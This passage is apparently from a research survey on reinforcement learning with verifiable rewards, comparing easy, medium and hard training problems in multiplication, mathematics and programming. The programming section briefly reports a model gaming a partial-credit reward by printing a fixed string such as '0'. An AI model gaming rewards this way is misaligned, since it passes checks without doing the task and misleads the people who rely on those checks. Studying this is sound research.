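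The sets for the 1.5B model make the fairer comparison because both end at nine digits. The widely spaced set devotes a third of its practice to nine-digit problems, compared with a seventh in the closely spaced set. For the 4B model, the widely spaced set ends at 18 digits and the closely spaced one at 10, so either the gap or the length of the hardest problems could explain the failure.

The widest workable gap between difficulty levels seems to depend on the model. Long multiplication of two N-digit numbers takes about N² single-digit products. Going from three digits to six, as in the 1.5B model's widely spaced set, multiplies the work by four. Going from six to ten, as in the 4B model's closely spaced set, multiplies it by 2.8. The two jumps are fairly similar in size, but training stalled on the first set and worked on the second.

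### How small errors add up over a long chain

The theory treats a problem as a chain of L steps. The prompt gives a starting state and L instructions, each of which turns the current state into another. The model writes the state after every step, but the reward depends only on the final state.

Let D, the model's margin at each step, be the probability that it picks the correct next state minus the probability that it picks any particular unrelated state. When there are many possible states, D is close to the success rate per step. Apart from lucky guesses, the model solves the whole problem with probability about D^L.

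Huang and colleagues prove that, once the correct state clearly stands out from the alternatives, the learning signal from problems of length L is proportional to

D^L (1 − D)

The D^L factor appears because useful reward comes from chains in which every step is correct. The 1 − D factor appears because a model that rarely makes mistakes has little left to correct. The signal is strongest at D = L/(L + 1), which is 0.83 for 5 steps and 0.978 for 45. At that point the model solves about 40% of the 5-step problems or 37% of the 45-step ones. These rates are close to the 50% at which the variance of a 0-or-1 reward peaks, and they may explain why RLVR worked best at the edge of competence in an earlier experiment.

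The table shows what the formulas give for three lengths. It uses the same D for every length, which is a simplification.

| D | Success, 5 steps | Success, 15 steps | Success, 45 steps | Signal, 5 steps | Signal, 15 steps | Signal, 45 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 3.5% | 0.004% | 0.066 | 0.0070 | 0.000009 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 21% | 0.9% | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 86% | 64% | 0.0095 | 0.0086 | 0.0064 |

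At D = 0.9, the model solves 59% of 5-step problems and 0.9% of 45-step ones, so the long problems provide a signal 68 times weaker. If practice on short problems raises D to 0.99, the model solves 64% of the 45-step problems, even if it never trains on them.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arithmetic in reverse to calculate how long a task a model can complete. If each step succeeds with probability p and one error ruins the task, the model has probability s of completing a task of ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At s = 50%, that is about 7 steps for p = 0.9, 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 steps for p = 0.999.

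Lucky guesses do not help the model learn the long problems. With 96 possible states, a random final state is correct about 1% of the time, so a batch of 512 random attempts would contain about five that earn a reward. Almost all of these would contain errors in the intermediate steps, so reinforcing them would not push the model in a consistent direction. Huang and colleagues prove that beyond a certain length, a model starting from near-random behaviour receives a training signal that shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem in their theory because it corrects each step separately.

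### Why gaps cause plateaus

The table shows why a model learns short problems first, but it understates how harmful a gap is. In the theory, D is lower on long problems than on short ones at the same point in training.

The reason is that the model has to find the right instruction in the prompt at each step. It does this with attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs different parts of its input. In a problem with L instructions, the correct one receives a share of attention of about

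e^q / (e^q + L − 1)

where q is a score that training adjusts. At the start q is zero and every instruction gets an equal share. The same q applies at every length, so practice on short problems also helps with long ones. But long problems contain more competing instructions. When e^q is 36, the correct instruction gets 90% of the attention in a 5-step problem and 45% in a 45-step one.

This creates a plateau. For example, suppose there are 100 states and a step starts to work once the correct instruction has a quarter of the attention. The theory then predicts a per-step error rate of roughly 100^(1 − 4a), where a is the correct instruction's share of the attention.

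- For 12-step problems to become learnable, e^q has to reach about 3.7. By then the correct instruction has 55% of the attention in 4-step problems, and the error rate there is about 0.4% per step.
- For 40-step problems, e^q has to reach 13. The share in 4-step problems is then 81%, and the error rate is about 0.003%.

If the mix contains only 4-step and 40-step problems, training on the 4-step problems has to raise q to the higher value. Their signal weakens as accuracy on them approaches 100%, and by the time q reaches that value, it is more than 100 times weaker than when 12-step problems would have become learnable. Adding 12-step problems would provide another source of signal before the 4-step problems stopped providing much.

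Huang and colleagues prove a theorem for each case. They call a length mastered when the model solves 99% of its problems, and they call progress visible when it solves 1%. Both theorems concern the time between mastering one length and making visible progress on the next. Here d is the number of states, and C is a constant describing how well the model tolerates divided attention (C = 4 in the example above).

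The plateau theorem covers mixes in which the ratio between neighbouring lengths is very large. The wait then grows as d^(C − 1), after which the model masters the new length quickly. The relay theorem covers mixes in which each length is a fixed multiple R of the one before, with R at least 2. The wait is then at most on the order of d^(CR/(C + R) − 1). With C = 4, the exponent is 3 for the plateau, 1 for a relay with R = 4 and 1/3 for a relay with R = 2. Both waits grow with the longest length in the mix and shrink with larger training updates. The wait depends mainly on how much signal the mastered problems still provide when the next length comes within reach.

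A long flat stretch followed by a sudden rise is often called grokking, and researchers have also seen it in programming tasks. In the theory, q keeps rising during the flat stretch although the reward barely changes. The zeros in the multiplication runs could therefore mean either a long wait or a permanent failure. GRPO could make the wait longer than the theory suggests, because the theory assumes an exact average over all possible attempts. If a model solves its short problems 99.9% of the time, about 99.2% of groups of eight attempts are all correct and so have zero advantage.

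The group also tested the theory on a small one-layer model with 96 states. Training on 5-step problems alone worked, but training on 15-step or 45-step problems alone made almost no progress. With a mix of 5, 15 and 45 steps, the model learned each length in turn, with only short plateaus. With a mix of 5 and 35 steps, success on the 35-step problems stayed near zero to the end. This is better evidence about gaps between lengths than the multiplication runs, because the model failed on the 35-step problems even though they were shorter than the 45-step ones and made up half of its training problems. Unlike in the theory, the order of the instructions in this experiment does not affect the result. The theorems exclude that case because it permits shortcuts, which Huang and colleagues consider mild at these lengths.

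### How well real models fit the theory

Real models lose accuracy on long chains faster than they would if their errors were independent. *H1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) joined GSM8K problems so that the answer to one became a number in the next. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 82.8% of single problems. With independent errors, it would have solved 68.5% of chains of two and 56.8% of chains of three, but it solved only 35.1% and 20.1%. Carrying a result forward evidently causes errors that do not appear in single problems. Training on single problems alone raised accuracy on chains of two to only 39.4%.

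Sinha and colleagues found that errors can also cause further errors. In their task, the model gets a list of words with numbers attached and keeps a running total as words come up one at a time. Qwen3-32B, the best model in their main comparison, was nearly perfect on the first word, but its chance of an error-free run without intermediate reasoning fell below 50% within 15 words. Planting mistakes in the earlier totals made later mistakes more likely. Models that reason before answering did not have this problem, so the assumption of independent errors may suit them better. Recent models still have difficulty with length. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by an average of about 43 percentage points between arithmetic procedures of 5 steps and 95 steps.

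If errors per step increase with length, practice on short problems transfers less than the simple formula implies, and a smooth mix is less certain to be enough. Motwani and colleagues trained on closely spaced lengths, chains of one to five problems, and found that an even mix brought no improvement on the longer chains. A staged curriculum raised accuracy on chains of five from 3.6% to 9.8%.

The relay theory does not readily explain this difference. The model already solved 35% of chains of two and 20% of chains of three, so the mix should have provided a usable signal from the start. The data set had only 200 examples per length, and the mix may have behaved differently in a larger one. Still, the result is a counterexample to the idea that closely spaced difficulties will always form a working curriculum on their own.

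### Do the short problems have to be there?

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a model that has to follow a chain of links to its end. If the training data include enough short chains, the model learns to move forward one link at a time, which works on chains of any length. If every training chain is long, the model stays almost unchanged even after a training time that grows exponentially with chain length. The proof assumes that the model starts with a slight preference for moving forward over moving backward.

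They also tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of arithmetic equations in which some variables depend on others. The table shows its accuracy on problems of complexity 15.

| Training problems | Accuracy at complexity 15 |
|---|---|
| Complexity 15 only | 52.9% |
| Even mix of complexity 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Even mix of complexity 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model trained only on problems up to complexity 10 did far better on the hardest problems than the model trained only on the hardest problems. Ran-Milo and colleagues then kept the training budget, the number of difficulty levels and the share of the hardest problems the same, and found that including simple problems still helped substantially, so the benefit did not come only from variety. However, hard-only training still reached 52.9% rather than failing completely, as in the theorem, and training on very simple problems alone did not transfer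 to complexity 15.

Their positive theorem covers mixes that contain only very short and very long chains. This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' warning about gaps, because under Huang and colleagues' theory a gap delays learning but doesn't prevent it. In both theories, the short problems can be enough for the model to learn, given enough time.

Both theories help explain the earlier puzzle experiments. Mordig and colleagues trained on consecutive lengths, so their shuffled mix had no gaps in length for a schedule to fix. The small E2H model needed one-move Blocksworld problems, which fits the idea that learning has to start from something the model can already do.

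### A new skill or a more reliable one?

Huang and colleagues assume that the model, given a state and the right instruction, already produces the next state almost perfectly. The part of the network that performs this operation stays frozen, and training changes only how reliably the model finds the right instruction. A 45-step problem can therefore go from unsolved to solved without the model learning a new operation.

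The theory's model starts with no preference for the right instruction and learns to find it from scratch, so the theory does not reduce everything to elicitation. A language model that can already multiply some three-digit numbers, by contrast, must be able to find the right digits at least some of the time. For that model, practice on short numbers probably makes an existing procedure reliable enough for longer calculations. The 1.5B model's rise to 90% within 100 updates also suggests that it already had most of the procedure.

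*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) shows how elicitation can produce a similar jump in another multiplication experiment. A model first learned from a mixture of examples, some with full working and some with only the answer. It then gave both kinds of answer itself, and the short ones were random guesses while the long, worked ones were correct. Reinforcement learning quickly raised accuracy and lengthened the answers, provided the earlier training had gone on long enough for some answers to be correct. The model could already multiply when it showed its working, and reinforcement learning mainly taught it to do so every time.

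*Rate or Fate?* (2026) sets a stricter limit by modelling how the share of correct solutions changes during RLVR. In its model, a share of exactly zero stays at zero, and training can only strengthen solutions the base model already produces. This limit does not apply to Huang and colleagues' long problems, because the success rate on them is tiny but not zero, and practice on other problems raises it. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) also supports the reliability interpretation. It divides the gains from outcome rewards into finishing answers, becoming more reliable and solving new problems, and finds that the last is rare.

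The theory covers only problems that become harder by becoming longer. Multiplication fits because a nine-digit product needs the same operations as a three-digit one, just more of them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that hard problems elsewhere may require rarer skills, planning or search. An olympiad problem may be hard because it needs an idea that no easier problem in the training set contains, and carrying out each step more reliably would not help a model find that idea.

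## Easy, medium and hard training problems in mathematics

Making a contest mathematics problem longer does not necessarily make it harder, as it does in multiplication, so researchers who compare easy and hard training problems sort existing ones by their published level or by how often a model solves them. Several groups have done this while holding the amount of training fixed, and their conclusions seem to conflict. One found that hard problems work best, another preferred medium ones, and a third found that small models did better on hard tests if they never trained on hard problems.

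### The hardest tenth of GSM8K

*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025) examines which problems a developer should choose when the budget covers only a tenth of a data set. Each model attempted the problems in GSM8K, the grade-school set, five times. The researchers then trained separate copies of the model on the tenth with the highest success rates, the tenth with the lowest, a tenth from around the median and a random tenth. They did the same with a set of puzzles about tracking seven objects through a series of swaps. Every run had 1,000 GRPO updates, with one problem and eight rollouts per update. The table shows the gains, in percentage points, on test problems from the same data set.

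| Data set and model | Easiest | Middle | Hardest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| GSM8K, Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 |
| Shuffled objects, Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | 13.6 | −1.6 |
| Shuffled objects, Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 22.4 | 12.5 |
| Shuffled objects, Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 32.8 | 28.8 |

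Training on the hardest tenth of problems gave the best results in every row, but on GSM8K it beat training on a random tenth by only 1 to 5 points. The puzzle had 125 training problems, so a tenth is about 12.

The large gap between training on hard problems and training on easy ones comes mostly from updates that carry no training signal. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, 34.1% of the groups from hard problems mixed successes and failures, compared with 24.5% from medium problems and 3.7% from easy ones. Out of 1,000 updates, that leaves about 341, 245 and 37 with any signal. The gain per update with a signal was about a tenth of a point at all three difficulties, so those updates may have been as useful on easy problems as on hard ones. Llama-3.1-8B, which started out weaker on GSM8K, got mixed results in 21% of its easy groups, and training on easy problems helped it almost as much as training on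 hard ones. A method that replaces zero-advantage groups, as DAPO does, might therefore close much of the gap.

In a second test, Pikus and colleagues trained only on problems that the model solved less than a quarter of the time. On GSM8K, three models trained this way scored between 84% and 92%, compared with 68% to 78% when trained on the same number of other problems.

All these results concern test problems of the same kind as the training problems. The only harder test was the first paper of AIME 2025, which has 15 questions, and only Qwen3-4B was tested on it. With eight attempts per question, the model solved five questions before training, five after training on easy or random problems, four after medium problems and six after hard problems. The group concludes that hard training generalizes better to harder problems, but a difference of one question cannot support that.

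The starting scores also look too low. Qwen3-14B gained 39.4 points on GSM8K, so it cannot have started above 61%. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 88.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, an older model half the size, before any reinforcement learning. The models in the hard-examples experiment probably lost points for reasons other than arithmetic, such as badly formatted or unfinished answers. If so, much of the gain came from eliciting abilities the models already had, and some of the "hard" problems were ones they could solve but failed to answer properly.

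### Problems that fail eight times out of eight

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reaches a different conclusion using MATH. Before training, the researchers sampled eight answers to each training problem from the model. They called a problem easy if all eight were correct, medium if one to seven were, and hard if none were. They then trained on each group using the same number of rollouts. The table gives the average score over five tests for three models, and the 7B Qwen model's scores on the two hardest tests.

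| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average | DeepSeek-Math-7B, average | Qwen 7B, AIME 2024 (of 30) | Qwen 7B, OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 36.1 | 21.3 | 8 | 30.1% |
| All | 37.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 | 9 | 39.4% |
| Easy | 33.6 | 43.0 | 20.8 | 6 | 38.1% |
| Medium | 38.1 | 47.6 | 21.3 | 10 | 41.7% |
| Hard | 31.9 | 35.4 | 19.7 | 6 | 27.7% |

The 7B Qwen model shows clear easy-to-hard transfer. Training on problems it had solved in all eight attempts raised its OlympiadBench score by eight points, while training on the hard group lowered it. The model can still learn from such easy problems because its true success rate on them may be below 100%. At a true rate of 90%, it would solve a problem in all eight attempts 43% of the time.

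The advantage of training on medium problems over the full set is less certain. It is half a point for the 1.5B model, and the paper gives two different averages, 37.6 and 36.7, for that model trained on all the data. DeepSeek-Math-7B did not improve with any group of problems. One of the paper's definitions also counts always-solved problems as medium, which would make "medium" mean every problem the model solved at least once. It is safer to conclude that leaving out the problems the model never solved did no harm.

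The researchers then trained the 1.5B model in separate runs on single problems, ten from each group. All 20 runs on easy or medium problems improved on the untrained model's MATH500 score of 64.0%, ending between 64.6% and 72.0%. The ten runs on hard problems ended between 48.0% and 71.4%. Training on a single problem can raise scores for reasons that have little to do with its content, but the contrast between the groups is still informative.

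On three of those ten hard problems, the model never produced a correct answer, and its scores barely changed. On the other seven, it eventually learned to get the reward almost every time, and its MATH500 score rose in four cases and fell in three. The best of these runs also had the highest OlympiadBench score of all 30 (37.2%). The model solved that run's problem 43% of the time at the start of training, so the label "hard" was probably wrong.

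A rare success can harm the model. On one geometry problem, the model sometimes wrote only the final answer, 40, and received full reward. Training on that problem cut the average response from 511 tokens to 46 and lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 65.0% to 48.4%. Groups of hard problems also include faulty ones. In one of the paper's examples, the question asks for the total cost of two weeks of pills, but the answer key gives the cost of one day, so the model's correct answer receives no reward.

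Hard problems were more useful for training when they were rewritten backwards to make them more solvable. In each rewrite, the model received the answer and had to find one of the numbers in the original question. The 1.5B model averaged 36.9 after training on the rewrites, compared with 31.9 after training on the originals. Each problem could yield several rewrites, so the extra variety may explain part of the improvement.

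### What the 13 new features show

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* uses a sparse autoencoder to see what changes inside the model. This second network breaks the model's internal activity into many features, each ideally tied to one recognisable pattern in the text. The researchers scored each of 24,576 features by how much more active it was on words associated with reasoning than on other words. In the training run on all the data, the scores of 13 features started near zero and rose steadily. One of these features responds to the phrase that introduces a final answer, one to openings such as "Identify the condition", one to "we can write" before an equation, and one to action words such as "test" and "using".

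The paper calls this direct evidence that RLVR builds new reasoning behaviours that the base model lacks. That goes too far, for several reasons:

- The researchers trained the autoencoder on the final model and then applied it to earlier versions. Its features therefore suit the final model best, and a weak early signal may partly reflect a poor fit.
- The earliest version in this analysis had already had two updates, and the paper does not show that the base model never produces these patterns. A base model that writes "The final answer is" in a few of its solutions could come to write it in most of them, which would be elicitation.
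- The score measures an association with certain words. To show that a feature contributes to reasoning, the researchers would need to switch it off and see whether accuracy falls.
- Training on hard problems alone produced 35 features of its own, compared with five for easy problems and four for medium ones, yet hard training gave the worst results. New features evidently do not imply better reasoning.

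The 13 features show that the structure of the model's solutions became steadily more explicit during training. The researchers also used reasoning features as an extra training signal, and the average score rose from 36.7 to 38.4. This suggests the features are useful, but it doesn't show where they came from.

### Hard problems and coverage

Average accuracy can hide an advantage of hard problems. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH, discarded the problems that the trained model still never solved, and grouped the rest into bands by its success rate. They then trained a new copy of the original model on each band. Accuracy improved substantially only on the easy bands. Accuracy on the hard bands barely improved, even when the model trained only on them.

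Part of this result follows from sorting problems by their success rate after training. A problem that the trained model solves 10% of the time cannot have gained more than 10 percentage points, so the hardest bands must show small gains. The separate runs on hard bands are better evidence, although they too use problems that a model had already failed to learn in one round of RLVR.

The researchers attribute the pattern to primacy bias, a tendency to rely on whatever the model learned first. They argue that RLVR changes a model so little that the model mostly reuses its existing internal representations, which suit the problems it can already solve. To test this, they replaced several published RLVR models with a linear approximation around their starting points. The approximation matched the real models closely (a divergence of 0.04 to 0.13) but failed for two models trained by supervised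 fine-tuning (12.7 and 17.9). Those two models had different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

Training on hard problems nevertheless increased coverage the most. The table shows pass@128, as a percentage, on three test sets, including Minerva, a set of quantitative problems.

| Model and training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
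| Qwen2.5-3B, none | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, all | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, easy | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, hard | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, none | 61.0 | 51.4 | 91.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, all | 50.4 | 51.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, hard | 57.8 | 51.6 | 89.1 |

Training on only the hard problems kept more coverage than training on all of them, but coverage was barely higher than the base model's. The gain on MATH500 was one problem, and Llama's coverage fell on two of the three sets. Nguyen and colleagues ran each configuration once.

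Extending hard training from 512 updates to 2,048 reduced coverage of the whole test set because the model forgot easier problems. But coverage kept rising on the test problems that the original model had never solved, and it rose more than after training on the full set. That comparison is the study's best evidence of generalization. It also shows that pass@k can fall while the model is learning to solve new problems, if it is also forgetting old ones.

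The group found the same pattern in a small experiment where they controlled what the model had learned beforehand. They trained an image classifier on handwritten digits, with some digits much rarer than others, and then applied GRPO. GRPO on the common digits reduced coverage, while GRPO on the rare ones raised it at first and then lowered it as the classifier forgot the common digits.

Yu, Jang and Yu (2026), in *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*, found something similar with a more direct measure of difficulty. They divided MATH into equal-sized easy, medium and hard sets, which the base model solved 9 to 11, 5 to 8, and 1 to 4 times out of 12, and ran GRPO on each with groups of 4, 8 and 16. Larger groups slightly improved average accuracy on every set, but pass@256 fell with group size on the easy set, peaked at groups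 of 8 on the medium set and rose steadily on the hard set. The researchers suggest that extra rollouts on easy problems reinforce a few familiar approaches at the expense of others. The base model had solved every problem in the hard set at least once, so it had some successes to learn from.

### The same problems for stronger and weaker models

Zeng and colleagues sorted problems by their published source and level, then trained two models on the same sets. The easy set contained GSM8K and level 1 of MATH, the medium set levels 1 to 4, and the hard set levels 3 to 5, with about 8,000 problems in each. Mistral-7B did worse as the problems got harder. Its training collapsed on the hard set, where its answers grew longer but no more accurate. Qwen2.5-7B did best on the hard set and worst on the easy one.

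The models' starting abilities explain the difference well. Before training, Mistral-7B solved 4.2% of MATH500 and Qwen2.5-7B solved 64.6%. If every problem had a success rate of 4.2%, about 71% of groups of eight answers would contain no correct answer. The share would probably be higher on the hard set, which leaves out the easiest levels. For Qwen, most of the same problems would give groups with both correct and incorrect answers.

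Training also improved results on harder contests, at least for the stronger model. In the group's main runs, which used only GSM8K and MATH problems, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 30.1% to 40.4% on OlympiadBench and from 0.3% to 15.6% on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts. Mistral-7B rose from 21.2% to 75.0% on GSM8K, but only from 2.4% to 4.1% on OlympiadBench, and it stayed near zero on AIME. These runs show that training on easier problems can improve contest results, but not which difficulty level helped most.

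A more direct test of easy-to-hard transfer comes from Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026), in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, gave them a short round of supervised fine-tuning, and then used GRPO on either levels 1 to 3 or levels 1 to 5 of MATH. The 1.5B model did better on the hard levels when it had never trained on them:

| Training problems, 1.5B model | Level 4 | Level 5 |
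|---|---|---|
| MATH levels 1 to 3 | 29.0% | 14.9% |
| MATH levels 1 to 5 | 24.9% | 12.5% |

The easy runs used about 45% as many training steps as the runs on the full dataset. To check whether shorter training explained the improvement, the researchers trained a model on a random sample of all five levels, equal in size to the easy set. It did worse than the model trained on the full dataset. For the 3B model, the choice of training set made little difference, with overall scores of 46.9% and 47.0%.

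Even training on GSM8K transferred well to MATH. On the MATH problems with numerical answers, the 1.5B model scored 44.6% after training on GSM8K and about 39% after training on MATH. On level 5 algebra problems, the GSM8K-trained model scored 27.3% and the MATH-trained model scored 21.7%. The smallest model was an exception, scoring 16.3% after training on GSM8K and more than 20% after training on MATH.

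Yadav and colleagues argue that unsolvable problems add noise to training. Under plain GRPO, such problems would provide no training signal, but these runs also rewarded correct formatting, so a group of wrong answers could still push the model towards better-formatted wrong answers. The models also hit length limits on hard problems. The harm may therefore depend on the reward and the token limit as well as on difficulty.

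### One scale of success rate

The table puts the different meanings of easy and hard on one scale. For SimpleRL-Zoo, the models' initial scores on GSM8K and MATH500 are a rough guide to the difficulty of its easy and hard sets.

| Study and measure | Easy | Medium | Hard | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pikus and colleagues, 5 attempts on GSM8K | Highest tenth | Around the median | 0–20% | Hard gives the largest gain on GSM8K |
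| Yu and colleagues, 12 attempts | 75–92% | 42–67% | 8–33% | Larger groups raise coverage on hard, lower it on easy |
| *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, 8 attempts | 100% | 13–88% | 0% | Medium best, hard worst |
| Nguyen and colleagues, success rate after a first RLVR run | Highest band | Middle bands | Lowest band above 0% | Hard best for coverage, with little gain in accuracy |
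| Zeng and colleagues, Mistral-7B | About 21% | Not measured | About 4% or less | Performance falls as difficulty rises |
| Zeng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | About 88% | Not measured | About 65% or less | Hard best |

The findings that hard problems are best and that easy ones are needed can both be true, because "hard" corresponds to different success rates in different experiments. Qwen2.5-7B could often solve its "hard" problems and had little left to learn from easier ones. The small model in the E2H experiments had a success rate of zero on "hard" Blocksworld puzzles, so it had to start with easier ones. This difference isn't visible in the published labels. For example, the hardest tenth of GSM8K, which worked well for Qwen3-14B, would fall entirely within the easy set of SimpleRL-Zoo.

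A few attempts may not show whether a hard problem is within a model's reach. The hardest GSM8K problems were solved at most once in five attempts, which is hard to distinguish from zero in eight. But when the Qwen3 models and Phi-4 trained on these problems, 30% to 40% of the groups of attempts included both successes and failures, so many of the problems were within reach. Of the ten hard MATH problems that were each used alone to train the 1.5B model, nine had a success rate of 2% or less at the start. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so it takes many more attempts to distinguish that problem from one with a 1% success rate.

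The results for the 1.5B model in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* are harder to explain. Adding level 4 and level 5 problems made the model worse, although a similar model in the E2H experiments could solve some problems at those levels before training. Those levels should therefore provide some signal.

Success rates also change during training. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) tracked 1,495 GSM8K problems through a GRPO run in which the average success rate rose from 66% to 80%. For the typical problem, the highest and lowest measured rates were 28 percentage points apart, and for 53% of problems, the rate reversed direction at least once by 12.5 points or more. Some of this variation is probably sampling noise.

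The results of Kordi and colleagues cannot be placed on this scale because their difficulty ratings did not come from the model in training. Their supervised fine-tuning also supplied correct solutions to problems the model would never solve, so a lack of successes cannot explain why their gains shrank as the difficulty gap widened. Transfer was limited from hard to easy problems as well as from easy to hard. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, training on the hardest problems made the 14B model worse on the easy ones. On GSM8K, the Qwen2.5 models transferred moderately well between difficulties, but the Llama models mostly did not. Transfer therefore requires a usable training signal, and what the model learns from one set of problems must also apply to the next.

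## Easy and hard training problems in programming

A model is much less likely to pass a whole set of tests by luck than to guess the final answer to a mathematics problem. Tests also allow partial credit. A program that passes 6 of 10 tests can earn 0.6 instead of 0, so a model might learn from programs that pass more tests, even on a problem it never solves. Partial credit therefore offers a second way to improve on hard programming problems, besides training on easier ones.

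### Two kinds of reward

Human programming contests differ in whether they give partial credit. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) explains that the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) gives points for each group of tests that a program passes. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) counts a problem only if a program passes every test. RLVR usually follows the ICPC rule. *RefineRL* (2026) compares this rule with two forms of partial credit. One gives a reward equal to the fraction of tests passed before the first failure. The other squares that fraction, so a program that passes the first half of the tests and then fails earns 0.25 instead of 0.5.

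Weak tests let incorrect programs pass, which makes even the all-or-nothing reward unreliable. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) found that many of the tests in CodeContests+, a collection of 11,636 contest problems, resemble one another, and that better tests let far fewer incorrect programs pass.

Partial credit can also reward programs that make no progress. In one *Agnostics* (2025) experiment, a 4B model learning to program in Lua earned a reward of 0.2 for any program that ran without an error but gave a wrong output. The model learned to collect this reward, sometimes with programs that printed a fixed string such as "0" regardless of the problem. It ended up worse at Lua than a version trained on Fortran.

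GRPO magnifies the problem because it scores each attempt only against the others in its group. Suppose a group contains eight incorrect programs, seven that pass 2 of 10 tests and one that passes 6. The program that passes 6 gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a fully correct program would get if the other seven passed no tests.

### Training on one level of difficulty

*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (Sancaktar, Zhang et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-8B Base separately on easy, medium and hard programming problems, with 3,036 problems in each set and an all-or-nothing reward. A larger model, GPT-OSS 120B, had written the problems and then attempted each one 32 times with less reasoning. It solved the easy problems in 81% to 91% of attempts, the medium ones in 41% to 59% and the hard ones in 5% to 16%.

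Training on easy problems gave the fastest early gains on LiveCodeBench, though the researchers suspect that these gains partly reflect overfitting to simple tasks. Training on medium problems took slightly longer but gave equal or better results overall, and better results on the medium and hard parts of the test. Training on hard problems was much slower and gave lower LiveCodeBench scores, although it remained competitive on MATH500 and AIME 2024.

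These labels describe difficulty for GPT-OSS 120B, and the 8B model being trained probably had much lower success rates. The "medium" problems may have been near the limit of its ability, and it may have almost never solved many of the "hard" ones. The group's version of GRPO also doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which gives rarely solved problems even less weight. The result therefore agrees with the mathematics experiments in which medium problems worked best, and it doesn't show that hard problems are useless to a stronger model.

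Li, Lv and colleagues (2026) got better results with a harder training set in *Scaling Data Difficulty*. They gathered contest problems from many sources, used a language model to rate their difficulty and removed many of the easy ones. This and other filtering left 13,300 problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct separately on this set and on DeepCoder, a widely used alternative, with the same settings. Training on the harder set led to LiveCodeBench scores that were 2.0 percentage points higher with GRPO and 4.4 points higher with DAPO, and the gain was larger on medium and hard problems than on easy ones. However, the new set also had more recent problems and more consistent formatting, so difficulty may explain only part of the gain.

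### Easier versions of the same problem

An easy problem may help with a hard one only if the two have something in common. Sancaktar and colleagues tested this by having the larger model write a medium and an easy version of each of 1,012 hard problems. One hard problem, for example, gives a map of connected places and asks for the smallest angle that covers all the directions leading out of each place. The medium version gives a list of compass directions and asks for the smallest angle that covers them, and the easy version asks for the angle between two directions.

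The comparison set had the same spread of difficulty, but its easy, medium and hard problems were unrelated. Training on the linked problems helped the model solve more of the medium and hard training problems. It made little difference on the benchmarks. Gains there were modest when training moved sharply from one level to the next, and results were inconsistent when the levels overlapped. Practice on an easy version evidently helped more with the problem it was based on than with hard programming problems in general. The unrelated set was also more varied, which may have offset some of the benefit of linking the problems.

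### Easy first or hard first

To test the effect of problem order, Sancaktar and colleagues used a larger collection with wider difficulty ranges. With the easy-first schedule, which moved from easy to medium to hard problems, the model learned quickly and did well on easy test problems but tended to fall behind on harder ones. Drawing evenly from all levels also worked poorly, because the easy problems dominated training.

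Training on medium problems first and somewhat easier ones later gave more balanced results, with higher scores on LiveCodeBench's medium problems and limited gains on the hard ones. When training shifted to the easier problems about halfway through, performance on medium and hard test problems levelled off and in some cases fell slightly. Starting with the hard problems was slower than starting with medium ones, and the results varied much more between repeated runs, probably because early progress depended on a few rare successes.

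The group attributes this to a model's attempts becoming less varied during reinforcement learning. If the model trains on problems it can already solve while its attempts are most varied, it has less chance of finding unusual solutions to hard problems later. The usual argument for a curriculum is the opposite, that starting with easy problems helps a model solve hard ones later.

The schedules differ in more than order, though. The sampling weights imply these shares of training:

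| Schedule | Easy | Easy to medium | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy first | 34% | 0% | 38% | 28% |
| Medium first | 0% | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| Hard first | 28% | 0% | 38% | 34% |

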